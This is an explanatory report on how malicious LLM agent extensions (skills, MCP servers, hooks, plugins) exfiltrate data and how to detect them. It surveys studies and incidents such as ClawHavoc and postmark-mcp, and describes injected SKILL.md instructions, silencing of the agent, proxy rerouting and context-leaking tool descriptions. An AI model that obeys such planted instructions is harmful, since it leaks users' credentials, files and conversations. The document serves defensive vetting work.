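# Detecting data exfiltration by malicious plugins and extensions for LLM agents

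## What agent extensions are and what they can reach

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model receives a task in ordinary language and requests an action, such as opening a file, running a shell command or calling a web service. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model requests the next action until the task is done. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are agents for programmers. They usually run on the programmer's computer, which also holds the source code, passwords and access keys that the work requires.

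A model's context is the text it works from at a given moment. It combines the maker's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's requests and the results of earlier actions in one stream.

An agent extension is any third-party add-on that gives an agent new abilities. Some extensions exfiltrate data, meaning they send credentials, files or conversations out of the user's control without permission. How much data an extension can send depends on its type and where its code runs.

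### Skills, MCP servers, hooks and plugins

A skill is a folder with only one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose (Agent Skills, the open standard's website). The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

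An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for listing tools and calling them. A calendar server might offer one tool that lists events and another that creates them, each with named parameters. The server can run on the user's machine or on someone else's.

Hooks run automatically, without the model choosing to run them. In Claude Code, a hook is a shell command, web request or other handler that the program runs when a certain event occurs, such as when a session starts, the user submits a prompt or the model is about to use a tool.

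Anthropic's *Plugins reference* defines a plugin as a self-contained directory of components, which can include skills, hooks and MCP servers. The word still causes confusion because it was also used for ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI closed in April 2024. Those plugins ran only on their publishers' servers, and each could do only what its reviewed manifest listed. Li and colleagues use that design as the baseline for assessing what its successors gave up.

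The labels overlap. Anthropic lets a skill's header declare hooks, which keep running for the rest of the session once someone has invoked the skill. A skill folder with a plugin manifest loads as a plugin and can include MCP servers. A reviewer who reads only a skill's prose instructions may therefore miss the parts that run automatically.

### One skill, from installation to use

Li and colleagues give the example of a skill called pdf-processing, which is described as extracting text and tables from PDF files. The user installs it, usually based on that description. When the agent next starts, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt.

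Suppose the user then asks for the tables in an invoice. The model compares the request with the skill descriptions it has and picks the skill that seems to fit. This choice doesn't rely on a register of verified names, so the author of a description has a good deal of influence over when the agent selects the skill. The agent then reads all of SKILL.md into its context and follows the instructions there to run a bundled script, extract.py, on the invoice through the shell.

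Only the script's output enters the context, not its source code. A script could therefore extract the tables correctly, copy the invoice to a stranger's server and return the tables, and the model would have no sign of the copying. The user wouldn't either, unless they had read the script or were monitoring the network.

Users grant a skill more than they approve, a mismatch Li and colleagues call the "consent gap". The user approves a description, and perhaps the SKILL.md as it stood that day, but the grant covers any action the agent can take, in every later session, even after the skill's content changes. An author can list the tools a skill needs in an optional allowed-tools field, but the standard does not require agents to enforce the list. Claude Code applies it when authorising tool use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it.

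### Whose privileges, and what they open

A program that the agent starts normally runs under the account of the person who started the agent, so it can open any file that person can open, including source code, documents, and the files where cloud tools and SSH (a remote login program) keep their keys. It also inherits environment variables, which are named values that one program passes to the programs it starts, and developers often keep passwords and API keys in them.

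Skill scripts and command hooks both run under these conditions. Anthropic warns that command hooks run with the user's full permissions and can read, change or delete any file the account can reach. Claude Code removes some telemetry variables from a hook's environment, and others only if a particular setting is on. Each hook also receives the path of the conversation file and data about the event that triggered it, such as a tool call's arguments or the prompt the user just typed.

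An HTTP hook needs no script because Claude Code itself sends the event data to a URL that the publisher writes into the configuration. A reviewer who checks only the code would therefore miss the hook.

MCP servers can be local or remote. Pluto Security, a security company, describes local servers as subprocesses with the user's full privileges. It describes remote servers as services on third-party infrastructure that the agent contacts over the web, signing in through OAuth, a standard way of granting a service limited access to an account. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP code as running on separately administered servers, which fits only the remote case.

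A local skill's scripts can search the disk, while a remote MCP server has no direct way to open a local file. The server receives only what the agent sends it, plus whatever the user's sign-in allows. But the agent can put anything from its context into a tool call, and the server's reply enters that context. A hostile reply could contain instructions to read a file and include it in the next call. The server can also request information from the user through a form during a task.

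A skill is easier to review than a remote server because a reviewer can read the skill's files but can't see the server's code. Red Hat (2026) points out that the operator of a remote server can change what it returns without any commit or review in the plugin's repository.

For an agent on the user's own machine, with no isolation switched on, the kinds of extension compare as follows.

| Kind | Where it runs, and as whom | Files, environment variables, credentials | Conversation | Network |
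|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill instructions | In the model's context; the agent acts on them with the user's privileges | Whatever the agent's tools can open or print | All of the current context | Through the agent's web tools and shell commands |
| Skill script | Local process, as the user | Any file the user can open; the environment it inherits | What the agent passes in; saved conversation files | Direct |
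| Command hook | Local process, as the user | Any file the user can open; the environment it inherits | Event data; saved conversation files | Direct |
| HTTP hook | Claude Code sends the request | No direct file access; variables that its headers name | Event data | The configured URL |
| Local MCP server | Local process, as the user | Any file the user can open; the variables it starts with | Tool arguments; saved conversation files | Direct |
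| Remote MCP server | The operator's machine | No direct file access; online accounts the user authorises | Tool arguments | The server is itself the destination |
| Plugin | Depends on its components | The sum of its components | The sum of its components | The sum of its components |

What an extension can reach also depends on isolation. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) on Anthropic's Claude API, but with full privileges on the host in Claude Code. Red Hat writes that nothing in a Claude Code plug-in runs in a sandbox. That is true by default, but Claude Code now offers optional file and network isolation. Even with isolation on, users cannot easily tell whether a sandbox is strict enough, because skill authors are not required to state what their skills need.

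### Who the attacker is

Liu and colleagues study attackers who publish their own extensions. Li and colleagues also consider attackers who steal a maintainer's credentials or account to take over an extension that people already use. In their threat model, the attacker can publish under any identity, change an extension after people have installed it, inflate its download counts, and control what a web address returns when the extension fetches it. The attacker cannot alter the model or force anyone to install anything. The defender can read the files beforehand, configure isolation, and watch file and network activity.

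How quickly a takeover spreads depends on whether automatic updates are on. Anthropic turns them on by default for most of its official marketplaces and off for community and third-party ones. If they are on, a bad release can reach existing users in their next session. Otherwise, it reaches only people who install or update afterwards, and everyone else stays on the old version and misses security fixes too.

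Sources disagree about how thoroughly plugins are checked before publication. Red Hat describes Claude Code's marketplace as having no central vetting. That seems too sweeping, because Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, a consultancy's paraphrase of the product's documentation, mentions a catalogue with automated safety screening that pins each plugin to a specific version of its code. The paraphrase also says that Anthropic does not control which MCP servers or other software a plugin includes.

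Two related problems fall outside this threat model, though each can also lead to data exfiltration. One is a security flaw in an extension whose publisher has no malicious intent. Pluto Security reported such a flaw in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace that read rule files from the project folder and passed their contents to the model through a trusted channel. Anyone who could plant a file in a repository could steer the agent of a Hookify user who opened that repository. Pluto Security tested five planted instructions against Claude Opus 4.6, and all five led the model to leak environment variables and local secrets.

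The other is the hostile web page. An agent reads a forum post or product review that contains instructions, and the model follows them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, found that 17.7% of the skills on the registry ClawHub fetch untrusted third-party content, many of them harmless by design. When a web page or planted file supplies the attack, the attacker's address is in that page or file, so searching the extension will not reveal it.

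Some extensions are hard to classify as malicious or benign. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a site for AI agents, whose instructions were to check the site periodically and replace the existing instructions with new ones downloaded from it. They report no attack, but whoever controls the site, now or later, can change the skill's instructions.

### Domains, addresses and requests

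Most exfiltration ends in a network request. In the URL `https://files.example.com/v1/upload?id=7`, the host is the domain name `files.example.com`, the path is `/v1/upload`, and the query string is `id=7`. An endpoint is the destination of a request, given as a domain name or IP address, often with a port (a number that selects a service on the machine) and a path. A hardcoded endpoint is one that the author wrote literally into the extension's files.

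People read domain names from right to left. `com` is the top-level domain, `example.com` is the name that someone registered, and `files.example.com` is a subdomain, which the owner of `example.com` can create at will and for free. `example.com` is the registrable domain, the shortest part of the name that one customer can register. It has two labels here but three under `co.uk`, and some hosting companies give each customer a separate subdomain, so two sites with the same last two labels may belong to unrelated people. Software usually finds the registrable domain with the Public Suffix List, which lists the endings under which people can register names. Someone blocking domains can block one subdomain or the whole registrable domain, but on a shared host, blocking the whole domain cuts off many innocent customers.

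Computers reach each other by IP address, a number such as 192.0.2.10. Before connecting to a domain, a program makes a DNS lookup, which asks the Domain Name System (the internet's directory of names) for the matching address. One address may serve thousands of unrelated sites, and a site can change its address within minutes while keeping its name. A program can also skip the lookup and connect directly to an IP address, which a filter that checks only DNS lookups would miss.

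After connecting, the program sends an HTTP request. GET requests normally fetch data and POST requests normally send it, but either can carry outgoing data in the path, the query string, the headers (labelled lines at the top of the request) or the body. Most traffic now uses HTTPS, which encrypts all of these, but someone watching the connection from outside can still see the IP address and usually the domain name.

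### Examining an extension

The registries are too large for people to read everything in them. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index public code repositories. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills on ClawHub as of 3 February 2026. Later that year, Li and colleagues put the size of the community marketplaces at hundreds of thousands of packages. Reviewers therefore rely on automated checks to decide which extensions a person should examine.

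Static analysis examines an extension's files without running them. It can cover a whole registry with little compute, including code that would rarely run. However, it is weak at determining intent. Liu and colleagues note that a script that reads environment variables may be loading its ordinary configuration or stealing keys, and the same line of code can do either. For skills, static analysis also has to cover prose, since SKILL.md can include an instruction to send a file without any script. Liu and colleagues matched text patterns in the scripts and used an LLM to read the instructions.

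Dynamic analysis runs the extension in an isolated environment and records what it does. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill in its own container, planted fake keys, and logged network traffic, file access and calls to the operating system. A fake key in an outgoing request is far stronger evidence of exfiltration than a suspicious line of code. However, behaviour that waits for a certain date or user may not appear during the run.

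Both methods look for a link between a source, where an extension reads sensitive data, and a sink, where data leaves the machine. For example, opening a file of cloud credentials is a source, and an HTTP request to `example.com` is a sink. Each is ordinary on its own, since deployment tools read credentials and weather tools send requests. The combination is suspicious when data flows from the source to the sink and nothing in the extension's stated purpose explains it. In a skill, the source and sink may be in different files, or the source may be a sentence in SKILL.md and the sink a line in a script, with the model passing the data between them.

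## How malicious extensions collect data and send it out

An extension that steals data has to find it, collect it and send it somewhere, and most attackers also try to hide the theft. Some of these steps leave traces only in the extension's files, while others also leave traces on the network.

### Four stages and their traces

Secrets are easy to find because developers keep them in standard places. SSH keys are in a folder named `.ssh`, Amazon's cloud keys are in `.aws`, and many tools, including agents, read their own keys from a text file named `.env`. The signs of this stage in an extension's files are those names, code that lists the home directory, and code that searches the environment variables for words such as "token" or "secret". The search creates no network traffic because it happens on the user's machine. Many extensions skip the search and open a specific file directly. Of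 the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, only 12 scanned the file system.

An extension collects data by copying file contents into memory, a temporary file or an archive. Static analysis can find the line that opens a credential file, and a sandbox that records file access will show the read. Collection produces no network traffic unless the extension is a remote MCP server, which collects data by having the agent pass it as a tool argument. In that case, a single request both collects and sends the data, and the trace in the files is a parameter in the tool's definition.

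A malicious extension must send data out to exfiltrate it, and this is usually the only stage visible in network logs. In the files, the destination may be a URL, an IP address, an email address, a messaging bot token or a line in a settings file. On the network, sending normally produces a DNS lookup, a connection and some volume of outgoing data, though encryption hides the contents.

Malicious extensions hide what they do mostly by not mentioning it. Liu and colleagues found hidden features, meaning capabilities that a reader could not infer from the public description, in 115 of the 157 skills (73.2%). Only 15 skills (9.5%) contained code that was encoded or scrambled to make it hard to read. Some developers deny the theft outright. One publisher's template assured users that their credentials were never transmitted, while the same skill downloaded and ran a script from the publisher's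 server. An attacker can also hide stolen data in network traffic by attaching it to a request that the extension would plausibly make anyway.

### How often these patterns occur in public skills

Liu and colleagues counted these patterns in 98,380 skills, a large part of the public supply. They defined 14 patterns from documented attacks and a pilot sample of 200 skills. Examples are reading environment variables whose names suggest keys, posting data to an outside domain, and downloading a script and immediately running it. Other patterns are instructions in the prose that override the user's instructions or steer the agent towards unsafe actions. They used GPT-5.2 to find these. In total, 4,287 skills (4.4%) matched at least one pattern.

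They then ran all 4,287 skills, calling each one three to five times with different inputs and stopping after 60 seconds. In 762 skills they saw a warning sign, such as a planted key leaving the container, a connection to an undocumented domain or an unexpected attempt to gain administrator rights. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of the 762 and counted a skill as malicious only if both rated it at least "probable", which left 157. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools that resemble attacks, such as credential managers and penetration-testing kits.

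The study confirmed about one skill in 630 as malicious. The researchers call this a lower bound because many triggers have no chance to fire in a 60-second run. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

Their definition of malicious also covers skills that don't exfiltrate data themselves. Only 90 of the 157 malicious skills contained a pattern for sending data out. Of the other 67, 42 ran injected commands or scripts downloaded from elsewhere, so any theft could take place in a program outside the package.

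Two patterns matter most for exfiltration: harvesting credentials and transmitting data to an outside server. They occur together in 58 skills.

| | Transmits data | Does not transmit |
|---|---|---|
| **Harvests credentials** | 58 | 43 |
| **Does not harvest** | 21 | 35 |

Skills that harvest credentials have higher odds of transmitting data (58 to 43) than the rest (21 to 35). An odds ratio measures how strongly two features are associated, with 1 meaning no association. Here it is (58 × 35) / (43 × 21), or about 2.25, which Liu and colleagues report as 2.24.

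The paper describes skills with credential harvesting as 2.2 times more likely to transmit data, which overstates the difference. The shares are 57% with harvesting and 38% without, so the harvesters are about 1.5 times as likely. The evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.09 to 4.66, and the p-value of 0.020 would remain significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons only if it had tested at most two of the 91 possible pairs. More than half of the skills also come from one template, so they are hardly independent observations.

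For someone vetting extensions, the bigger limitation is that all 157 skills in the table are malicious, so the odds ratio can't show whether the combination separates malicious skills from benign ones. Legitimate deployment tools can have both features too.

The researchers counted 632 vulnerabilities, their term for each instance of a pattern, and found 532 (84.2%) in the instruction file, SKILL.md, and 8.5% in script files. Only 209 of the 632 belong to the four instruction-level patterns, so at least 323 of the instances in SKILL.md must be something other than persuasive prose, such as a shell command that the agent or user is supposed to run. A scanner therefore has to check commands in the Markdown as carefully as it checks scripts.

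Undocumented network endpoints were the most common type of hidden feature, making up 47.2% of all hidden features in the skills, followed by conditional triggers at 18.4%. This is encouraging for defenders, because they can compare the addresses in a skill's files with its description without decoding anything or guessing the author's intentions.

One publisher accounts for much of all these totals, with 85 of the 157 skills and 370 of the 632 vulnerabilities. Each of the 85 skills impersonated a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines. The SKILL.md finding still holds without this publisher, because even if all 370 of its vulnerabilities were in SKILL.md, 162 of the remaining 262 (62%) would be there too. The figure for hidden features can't be checked in the same way.

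### Scripts that post to a server

The simplest method is a script that reads a secret and sends it out. Liu and colleagues describe Flow Nexus, a workflow skill that lists the contents of the `.ssh` and `.aws` folders, gathers credentials from environment variables and sends them to a fixed address presented as an analytics service. The label is plausible because much legitimate software reports usage statistics.

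Another skill was a copy of a legitimate one for making presentations, with three lines added. These told the agent to run a "backup" script on the user's file, and the script uploaded the file to an outside server. A reviewer who skimmed the 487 lines would probably have missed the added lines, but a line-by-line comparison with the original would have shown them immediately.

Malicious extensions can send stolen data to a public third-party service instead of the attacker's own server. Koi (2026), a security company, found a weather skill on ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, that read the agent's `.env` file and posted it to webhook.site, where anyone can obtain a URL and read whatever arrives there. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) adds that the skill did fetch the weather, and that it sent the secrets in the same message as the forecast. According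 to the same report, OpenClaw users typically keep their paid model keys in the `.env` file.

In all three cases, the script contains the address, and the user's machine connects to it directly. Such an address doesn't prove that a skill is malicious, though. Lakera, an AI security company, found a skill that sent users' login details for a preprint site to a bare IP address, and classed it as opaque and insecure credential handling rather than malware.

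### Instructions that make the agent send the data

An author can also write the request into SKILL.md so that the agent sends the data with its own web or shell tools. VirusTotal describes a skill called wake-up, billed as a "collective consciousness" for agents. It adds a file of instructions that the agent processes every four hours, each time contacting the author's server, uploading "fragments", and checking for new instructions. VirusTotal's analysts think the current version is an art project or social experiment. The mechanism would work equally well for theft, since the operator can change the instructions at any time, as with the Moltbook skill.

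Attackers who write malicious skills also have to stop the agent from telling the user what it is doing. Liu and colleagues found a Slack skill that forbids the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Instructions like this are useful evidence, because an honest developer rarely needs to keep the agent quiet. The network log is less useful. The request that sends the data out comes from the agent's own process, as do its legitimate web requests, so the log doesn't show which skill prompted it.

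Of the 157 skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without overriding the agent's instructions, only 16 overrode the instructions without downloading and running outside code, and eight did both. The 16 were much less likely to exfiltrate data than the 110, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the people who wrote them mostly wanted control over the agent.

### Tools that ask for more context than they need

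*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats theft of the conversation separately from theft of files, because a tool receives the conversation only if the agent passes it on. Three of the 13 harmful behaviours it lists are forms of exfiltration: sending the prompt and the record of the agent's actions to a remote endpoint, saving them in a local file for later, and sending local files that hold the agent's memory, documents or credentials.

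To test scanners, researchers had coding models write 1,300 malicious tools and embedded the same behaviours in 5,727 real tools from public directories. A working tool cost between one and three cents to generate with the commercial models they priced. The scanners missed many of the malicious tools and raised false alarms on many benign ones. Because the researchers made the malicious tools for testing, the results don't show how common such tools are, but they suggest that attackers can produce varied code cheaply.

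*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets the agent to hand over its context. For the theft to work, the agent must choose the malicious tool, pass its context as an argument, and run code that forwards the argument to the attacker. Jia, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write tool names and descriptions that bring about the first two steps, testing each candidate on simulated users. The descriptions present the extra information as something the tool needs to work correctly, with no overt order to leak it. The attack extracted user prompts, conversation history and lists of installed tools. The detectors they tried, which look for suspicious wording, were not an adequate defence.

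A tool's parameters are easier to judge than its description. A currency converter needs only an amount and two currencies, so it has no need for a field containing the conversation so far. Liu and colleagues labelled 35 cases of leaked context or data in their set of 157 skills, so such leaks do happen outside the laboratory, but they don't attribute those cases to tool descriptions of this kind.

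A local MCP server that forwards the data it receives normally has the attacker's address in its code. With a remote server, the only address in the user's files is that of the server itself, which the user added on purpose.

### Hooks that copy each tool result

Hooks are well suited to copying everything because they run automatically. Liu and colleagues describe a skill named Hooks Automation that registers hooks that run before and after each tool call. The first set monitors the agent's actions, and the second sends the results to external servers. Another set copies out the agent's memory when the session ends. The attacker receives whatever the agent reads, including files the user never thought of as part of the conversation.

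A reviewer can find the hook in the extension's configuration, and the address either there or in the script the hook runs. The traffic has a recognisable pattern, with an outgoing request after each tool call. Two other skills used hooks to stay dormant until a particular codeword appeared, so a short test run might not show this pattern.

### Settings that route model traffic through a proxy

An agent sends its context to the model's provider with every request, so anyone who can change the destination address can receive all of that context. Liu and colleagues found a skill called Plan Refine that redirected all Claude API calls to an outside proxy and replaced every Claude model name with the name of a custom model. The proxy's operator could read every prompt, code snippet and document in those calls. The skill also switched off the agent's permission checks.

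Companies often route model traffic through their own gateways, so a changed API address isn't suspicious in itself. It is suspicious when a third-party skill makes the change, unless the skill's stated purpose is to provide a gateway. The new address has to be somewhere in the settings or launch command, and in the network log, traffic to another host replaces similar traffic to the model provider. There is no separate upload, so a defender looking for an extra connection may miss it.

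Lakera reports a less clear case, in which a market-analysis skill routed traffic through unverified HTTP endpoints. The company found no explicit malware, but users had little way of knowing who could read their data in transit.

Configuration can also point an agent at the attacker's account on a legitimate service. Lark Agent, a skill in the study by Liu and colleagues, came with an MCP configuration containing the skill author's API credentials. Anyone who installed it got a server connected to the attacker's workspace on Lark, an office collaboration service. In such cases the host name may be legitimate, and the credentials give the attacker access.

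### Hidden email recipients

An extension that sends email for the user can add another recipient. One skill in the study by Liu and colleagues instructed the agent to blind-copy messages to the skill author's address without asking or telling the user. The MCP server postmark-mcp instead had the extra recipient written into its code.

Koi disclosed postmark-mcp on 25 September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Postmark, a commercial email service, maintains its own MCP server on GitHub. Someone unconnected with the company copied that code and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked only as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address at a domain the same developer apparently used for another project. Koi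 describes it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

Koi reports that the package could be trusted for months before it became malicious, but the dates that others report don't fit this. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reports in *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the package was clean for about two days. It is still an example of an extension that changes after someone has checked it.

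The number of victims is uncertain too. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were sending the attacker between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) put total downloads at 1,643, but not every download represents a separate organisation using the tool. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

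The user's machine connects only to Postmark, as it should, and Postmark's servers deliver the copy. A filter on the user's machine therefore has no connection to the attacker's domain to block. However, the attacker's email address is in the code, so a scanner that collects email addresses as well as URLs will find it. The address also appears in the email service's logs, where Koi advises users to look.

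### Messaging bots

Messaging services let programs send messages through bots, which attackers can use to receive stolen data. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a cluster of ClawHub skills from one publisher sent cryptocurrency private keys out through the Telegram Bot API. The skills' names suggested they were tools for the prediction market Polymarket. The cluster didn't depend on the servers behind the larger ClawHub campaign, so blocking those servers would not have stopped it.

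A July 2026 campaign on npm further illustrates the channel, although its packages were not agent extensions. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-11115* (2026), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious open-source packages, one publisher released on a single day 25 packages aimed at cryptocurrency developers. Installing the package ran a script that read SSH keys, wallet files and `.env` files and posted them to a Telegram bot whose details were hardcoded.

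When a malicious extension sends data through a Telegram bot, the request goes to a host that belongs to Telegram. The request identifies the attacker through the bot's token, which is part of the URL path, and the ID of the chat that receives the message. Both can appear in the extension's files, but HTTPS hides them from anyone monitoring the network, who sees only a connection to Telegram. The same kind of connection appears when a user chats with their own agent through Telegram.

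### A second program that does the stealing

The skills in the largest known campaign on ClawHub stole almost nothing themselves. Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the registry and published the results in early February 2026. It found 341 malicious skills (12%), 335 of them from a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The ClawHavoc skills posed as wallet trackers, YouTube tools, finance utilities and, under misspelt names, ClawHub's own program.

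Each skill had a professional-looking description with a prerequisites section that listed another program as required. The instructions for Windows were to download a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't open, and run the program inside. The instructions for Mac were to copy a command from a text-sharing site into a terminal, where it fetched and ran a program from the attacker's server.

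On Macs that program was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat sessions, SSH keys and documents. The Windows program recorded keystrokes. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes 314 malicious skills from one ClawHub account. Its fingerprints for the Windows and Mac programs match Koi's, so the two companies were evidently looking at the same operation. No antivirus engine flagged the skill package that VirusTotal examined, because it contained almost no code.

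By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Lakera examined 221 skills in depth, tied 44 of them to ClawHavoc, and counted at least 12,559 downloads. Publishers can inflate download counts, so this is a poor estimate of the number of victims. Koi's 12% rate is about 75 times the rate that Liu and colleagues found on two other registries a few weeks earlier. Liu and colleagues' stricter method explains part of the gap, but a single active attacker can also change a registry's rate within days.

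ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal screen its skills. Unit 42 still found five harmful skills available between February and May 2026. Two used the ClawHavoc trick with a new server and a different data-stealing program, and ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them. The original server was still delivering malware more than three months after Koi exposed it, so blocking its address remained worthwhile.

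This method is hard to detect because the extension's files contain the download address, while the address that receives the stolen data is in the downloaded program. Koi found only 17 readable strings in the Mac program because its makers had encrypted the rest. The download address may belong to the attacker or to a legitimate code-hosting or text-sharing site. Unit 42 notes that a text-sharing site also lets the attacker change the command without editing the published skill. On the network, a defender would see a script or program arrive, followed by uploads from a process that is neither the agent nor the skill.

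Some skills fetch a command that gives the attacker a live terminal on the machine. VirusTotal traced one such case, a Polymarket skill with over 460 lines of mostly working code. The connection opened as soon as the script started, even if the user had only asked for its help text. The skill has no code that reads credentials, since the attacker can do that by hand once connected. The only sign of this in the files is the line that contacts a fixed IP address.

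### Where each channel's destination appears

The table describes the forms these cases took. An author can also have the extension assemble an address at runtime, so its files contain no complete endpoint.

| Channel | Hardcoded endpoint in the extension's files? | Who owns the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Script that posts data | Yes, a domain or IP address in the script | The attacker, or a shared service such as a request-capture site |
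| Instructions that make the agent send | Usually, in SKILL.md or a file it points to | The attacker, or any service the agent can already use |
| Tool that asks for too much context | Local server: yes, in its code. Remote server: only the server's own address | The attacker |
| Hook that copies tool results | Yes, in the hook's configuration or the script it runs | The attacker |
| Settings that reroute model traffic | Yes, in the settings or launch command | The attacker |
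| Hidden email recipient | An email address, but no attacker URL | The email service owns the host that the machine contacts; the attacker owns the mailbox |
| Messaging bot | Yes, the messaging service's host with the attacker's bot token | The messaging company owns the host; the attacker controls the bot |
| Downloaded second program | Yes for the download; the address that receives the data is in the second program | Download: the attacker or a shared hosting site. Stolen data: the attacker |

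## Extracting network endpoints from an extension without running it

In most of the cases above, the extension's files contained either the address that received the data or the address that supplied the program that stole it. A reviewer can therefore learn a lot by listing every endpoint in the files, but still has to judge which ones are malicious. The list also shows where the extension picks a destination that nobody can know in advance.

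The example in this section is a made-up skill called invoice-totals, which adds up the amounts in a folder of invoices. It uses only addresses that internet standards reserve for documentation, so none leads to a real service. The skill has five files: instructions in `SKILL.md`, settings in `config.json`, the script `report.py`, the archive `templates.zip`, and `requirements.txt`, which names a Python package the script needs.

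### Listing the files

The list should cover every file in the folder, including hidden files and files not mentioned in the instructions. For a plugin, it also has to cover the hook and MCP settings, because an HTTP hook or a remote server may be just a URL in those settings.

The reviewer should unpack archives and add their contents to the list. In invoice-totals, `templates.zip` holds some spreadsheet templates and a shell script, `setup.sh`, which a search of the top folder would miss. The reviewer should separately note any archive that needs a password, since the ClawHavoc skills relied on one. Compiled files matter too, because a skill can include `.pyc` files, whose compiled Python may not match the readable source beside them. Cisco's open-source *Skill Scanner* has a separate check for this.

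A dependency is code that the extension needs but doesn't include. The reviewer should download the package named in `requirements.txt`, and any packages it needs in turn, and search them as if they were part of the skill. The reviewer should not install them, because installation can run code. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, another open-source scanner, looks up dependencies in the OSV database. This lookup takes seconds but finds only problems already reported.

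### Searching the text

The simplest technique is to search the files with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to match. A regular expression for URLs might match `http://` or `https://` followed by a host name. This works on any readable file, and it also finds URLs in Markdown comments, which are hidden when the page is displayed. In invoice-totals it finds four addresses: a documentation link and an upload address in `SKILL.md`, an exchange-rate service in `config.json`, and an IP address in the unpacked `setup.sh`.

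Addresses without `https://` are harder to find because many file names look like domains. The ending `.md` belongs to Moldova, `.sh` to Saint Helena and `.py` to Paraguay, so a search for bare domains will report `SKILL.md`, `setup.sh` and `report.py`. Excluding the names of files in the extension's folder removes most of these. A four-part version number such as 1.2.3.4 also looks like an IP address, and only the surrounding text shows which it is.

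The search should also collect email addresses and access tokens, which identified the attacker in the hidden-recipient and messaging-bot cases. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found hardcoded secrets in 34 ClawHub skills and in 32% of their confirmed malicious samples. Some were developers' own keys, leaked by accident, while others appeared to be meant to sign the skill in to the attacker's receiving endpoint.

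YARA is a rule language that malware analysts use to search files for combinations of patterns. A YARA rule lists strings, regular expressions or byte sequences and sets a condition, for example that a file must contain both the path of a cloud credential file and the name of a request-capture site. A match on this rule shows that both strings are in the file, but not that the credentials are sent to the site. YARA also works on binary files. *yara-rule-authoring*, a skill from the security company Trail of Bits, explains that YARA picks four-byte fragments out of each string to search quickly, so rules need strings with distinctive fragments.

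### An address that VirusTotal did not flag

Plain text search can find things that a malware scanner misses. Around March 2026, Christopher Lusk, a product security engineer, wrote a static scanner called WAINGRO and ran its 28 rules over an archive of 30,037 ClawHub skills. He tested his own tool and reported the results himself in North Echo's *I Scanned 30,000 AI Agent Skills for Malware. Here's What I Found*. The scan took about six minutes on a small desktop computer and raised 263,693 findings. He then spent about five hours reviewing 589 flagged skills, and classed 43 as malicious (0.14% of the registry) and another 401 as suspicious.

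Twelve of the 43 contained the same IP address, which the security company Bitdefender had already linked to ClawHavoc. All twelve posed as security scanners and instructed the agent to send data from the workspace to that address. Ten accounts had published them, so someone reviewing one account at a time would have had little reason to connect them. Searching the whole registry for the address finds all twelve.

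Lusk's comparison table credits WAINGRO with detecting 12 of the 12, ClawHub's own moderation with nine and VirusTotal with none. These scores aren't comparable:

- Lusk checked only the eight skills that were still live, and VirusTotal rated all eight benign. The other four count as misses without a check.
- ClawHub had flagged five of the eight live skills. The table's nine makes sense only if the four missing skills count as caught, so the same four skills seem to count for ClawHub and against VirusTotal.
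- WAINGRO's perfect score is circular, because the twelve are the skills that WAINGRO found. Any related skills it missed aren't in the count.

The eight live skills are still good evidence that extracting addresses is useful. When Lusk looked up the IP address itself on VirusTotal, 23 of 94 security vendors flagged it. He explains that VirusTotal doesn't look up addresses that appear as text inside a file it scans, but a reviewer can extract the address and look it up separately.

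### Parsing code and resolving constants

Code often builds an address from pieces, and then no single line contains the whole of it. Lines 4 to 6 of `report.py` do this:

```python
TEAM = "stats"
ZONE = "example"
USAGE_URL = "https://" + TEAM + "." + ZONE + ".net/v1/usage"
```

If an extension stores an address in parts, a search for URLs can find `https://` with no host after it, and a search for domains can find nothing. The developer may not be trying to hide anything, since programs often keep the parts of an address in separate constants.

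A parser solves this by turning the code into a syntax tree, a nested structure in which each assignment, function call and piece of text is a separate node. For line 6, the tree contains three pieces of text and two names joined by additions. The scanner looks up the values assigned to `TEAM` and `ZONE`, substitutes them and joins the pieces to get `https://stats.example.net/v1/usage`, all without running the skill's code. If different branches assign different values to a name, the scanner should record every resulting address.

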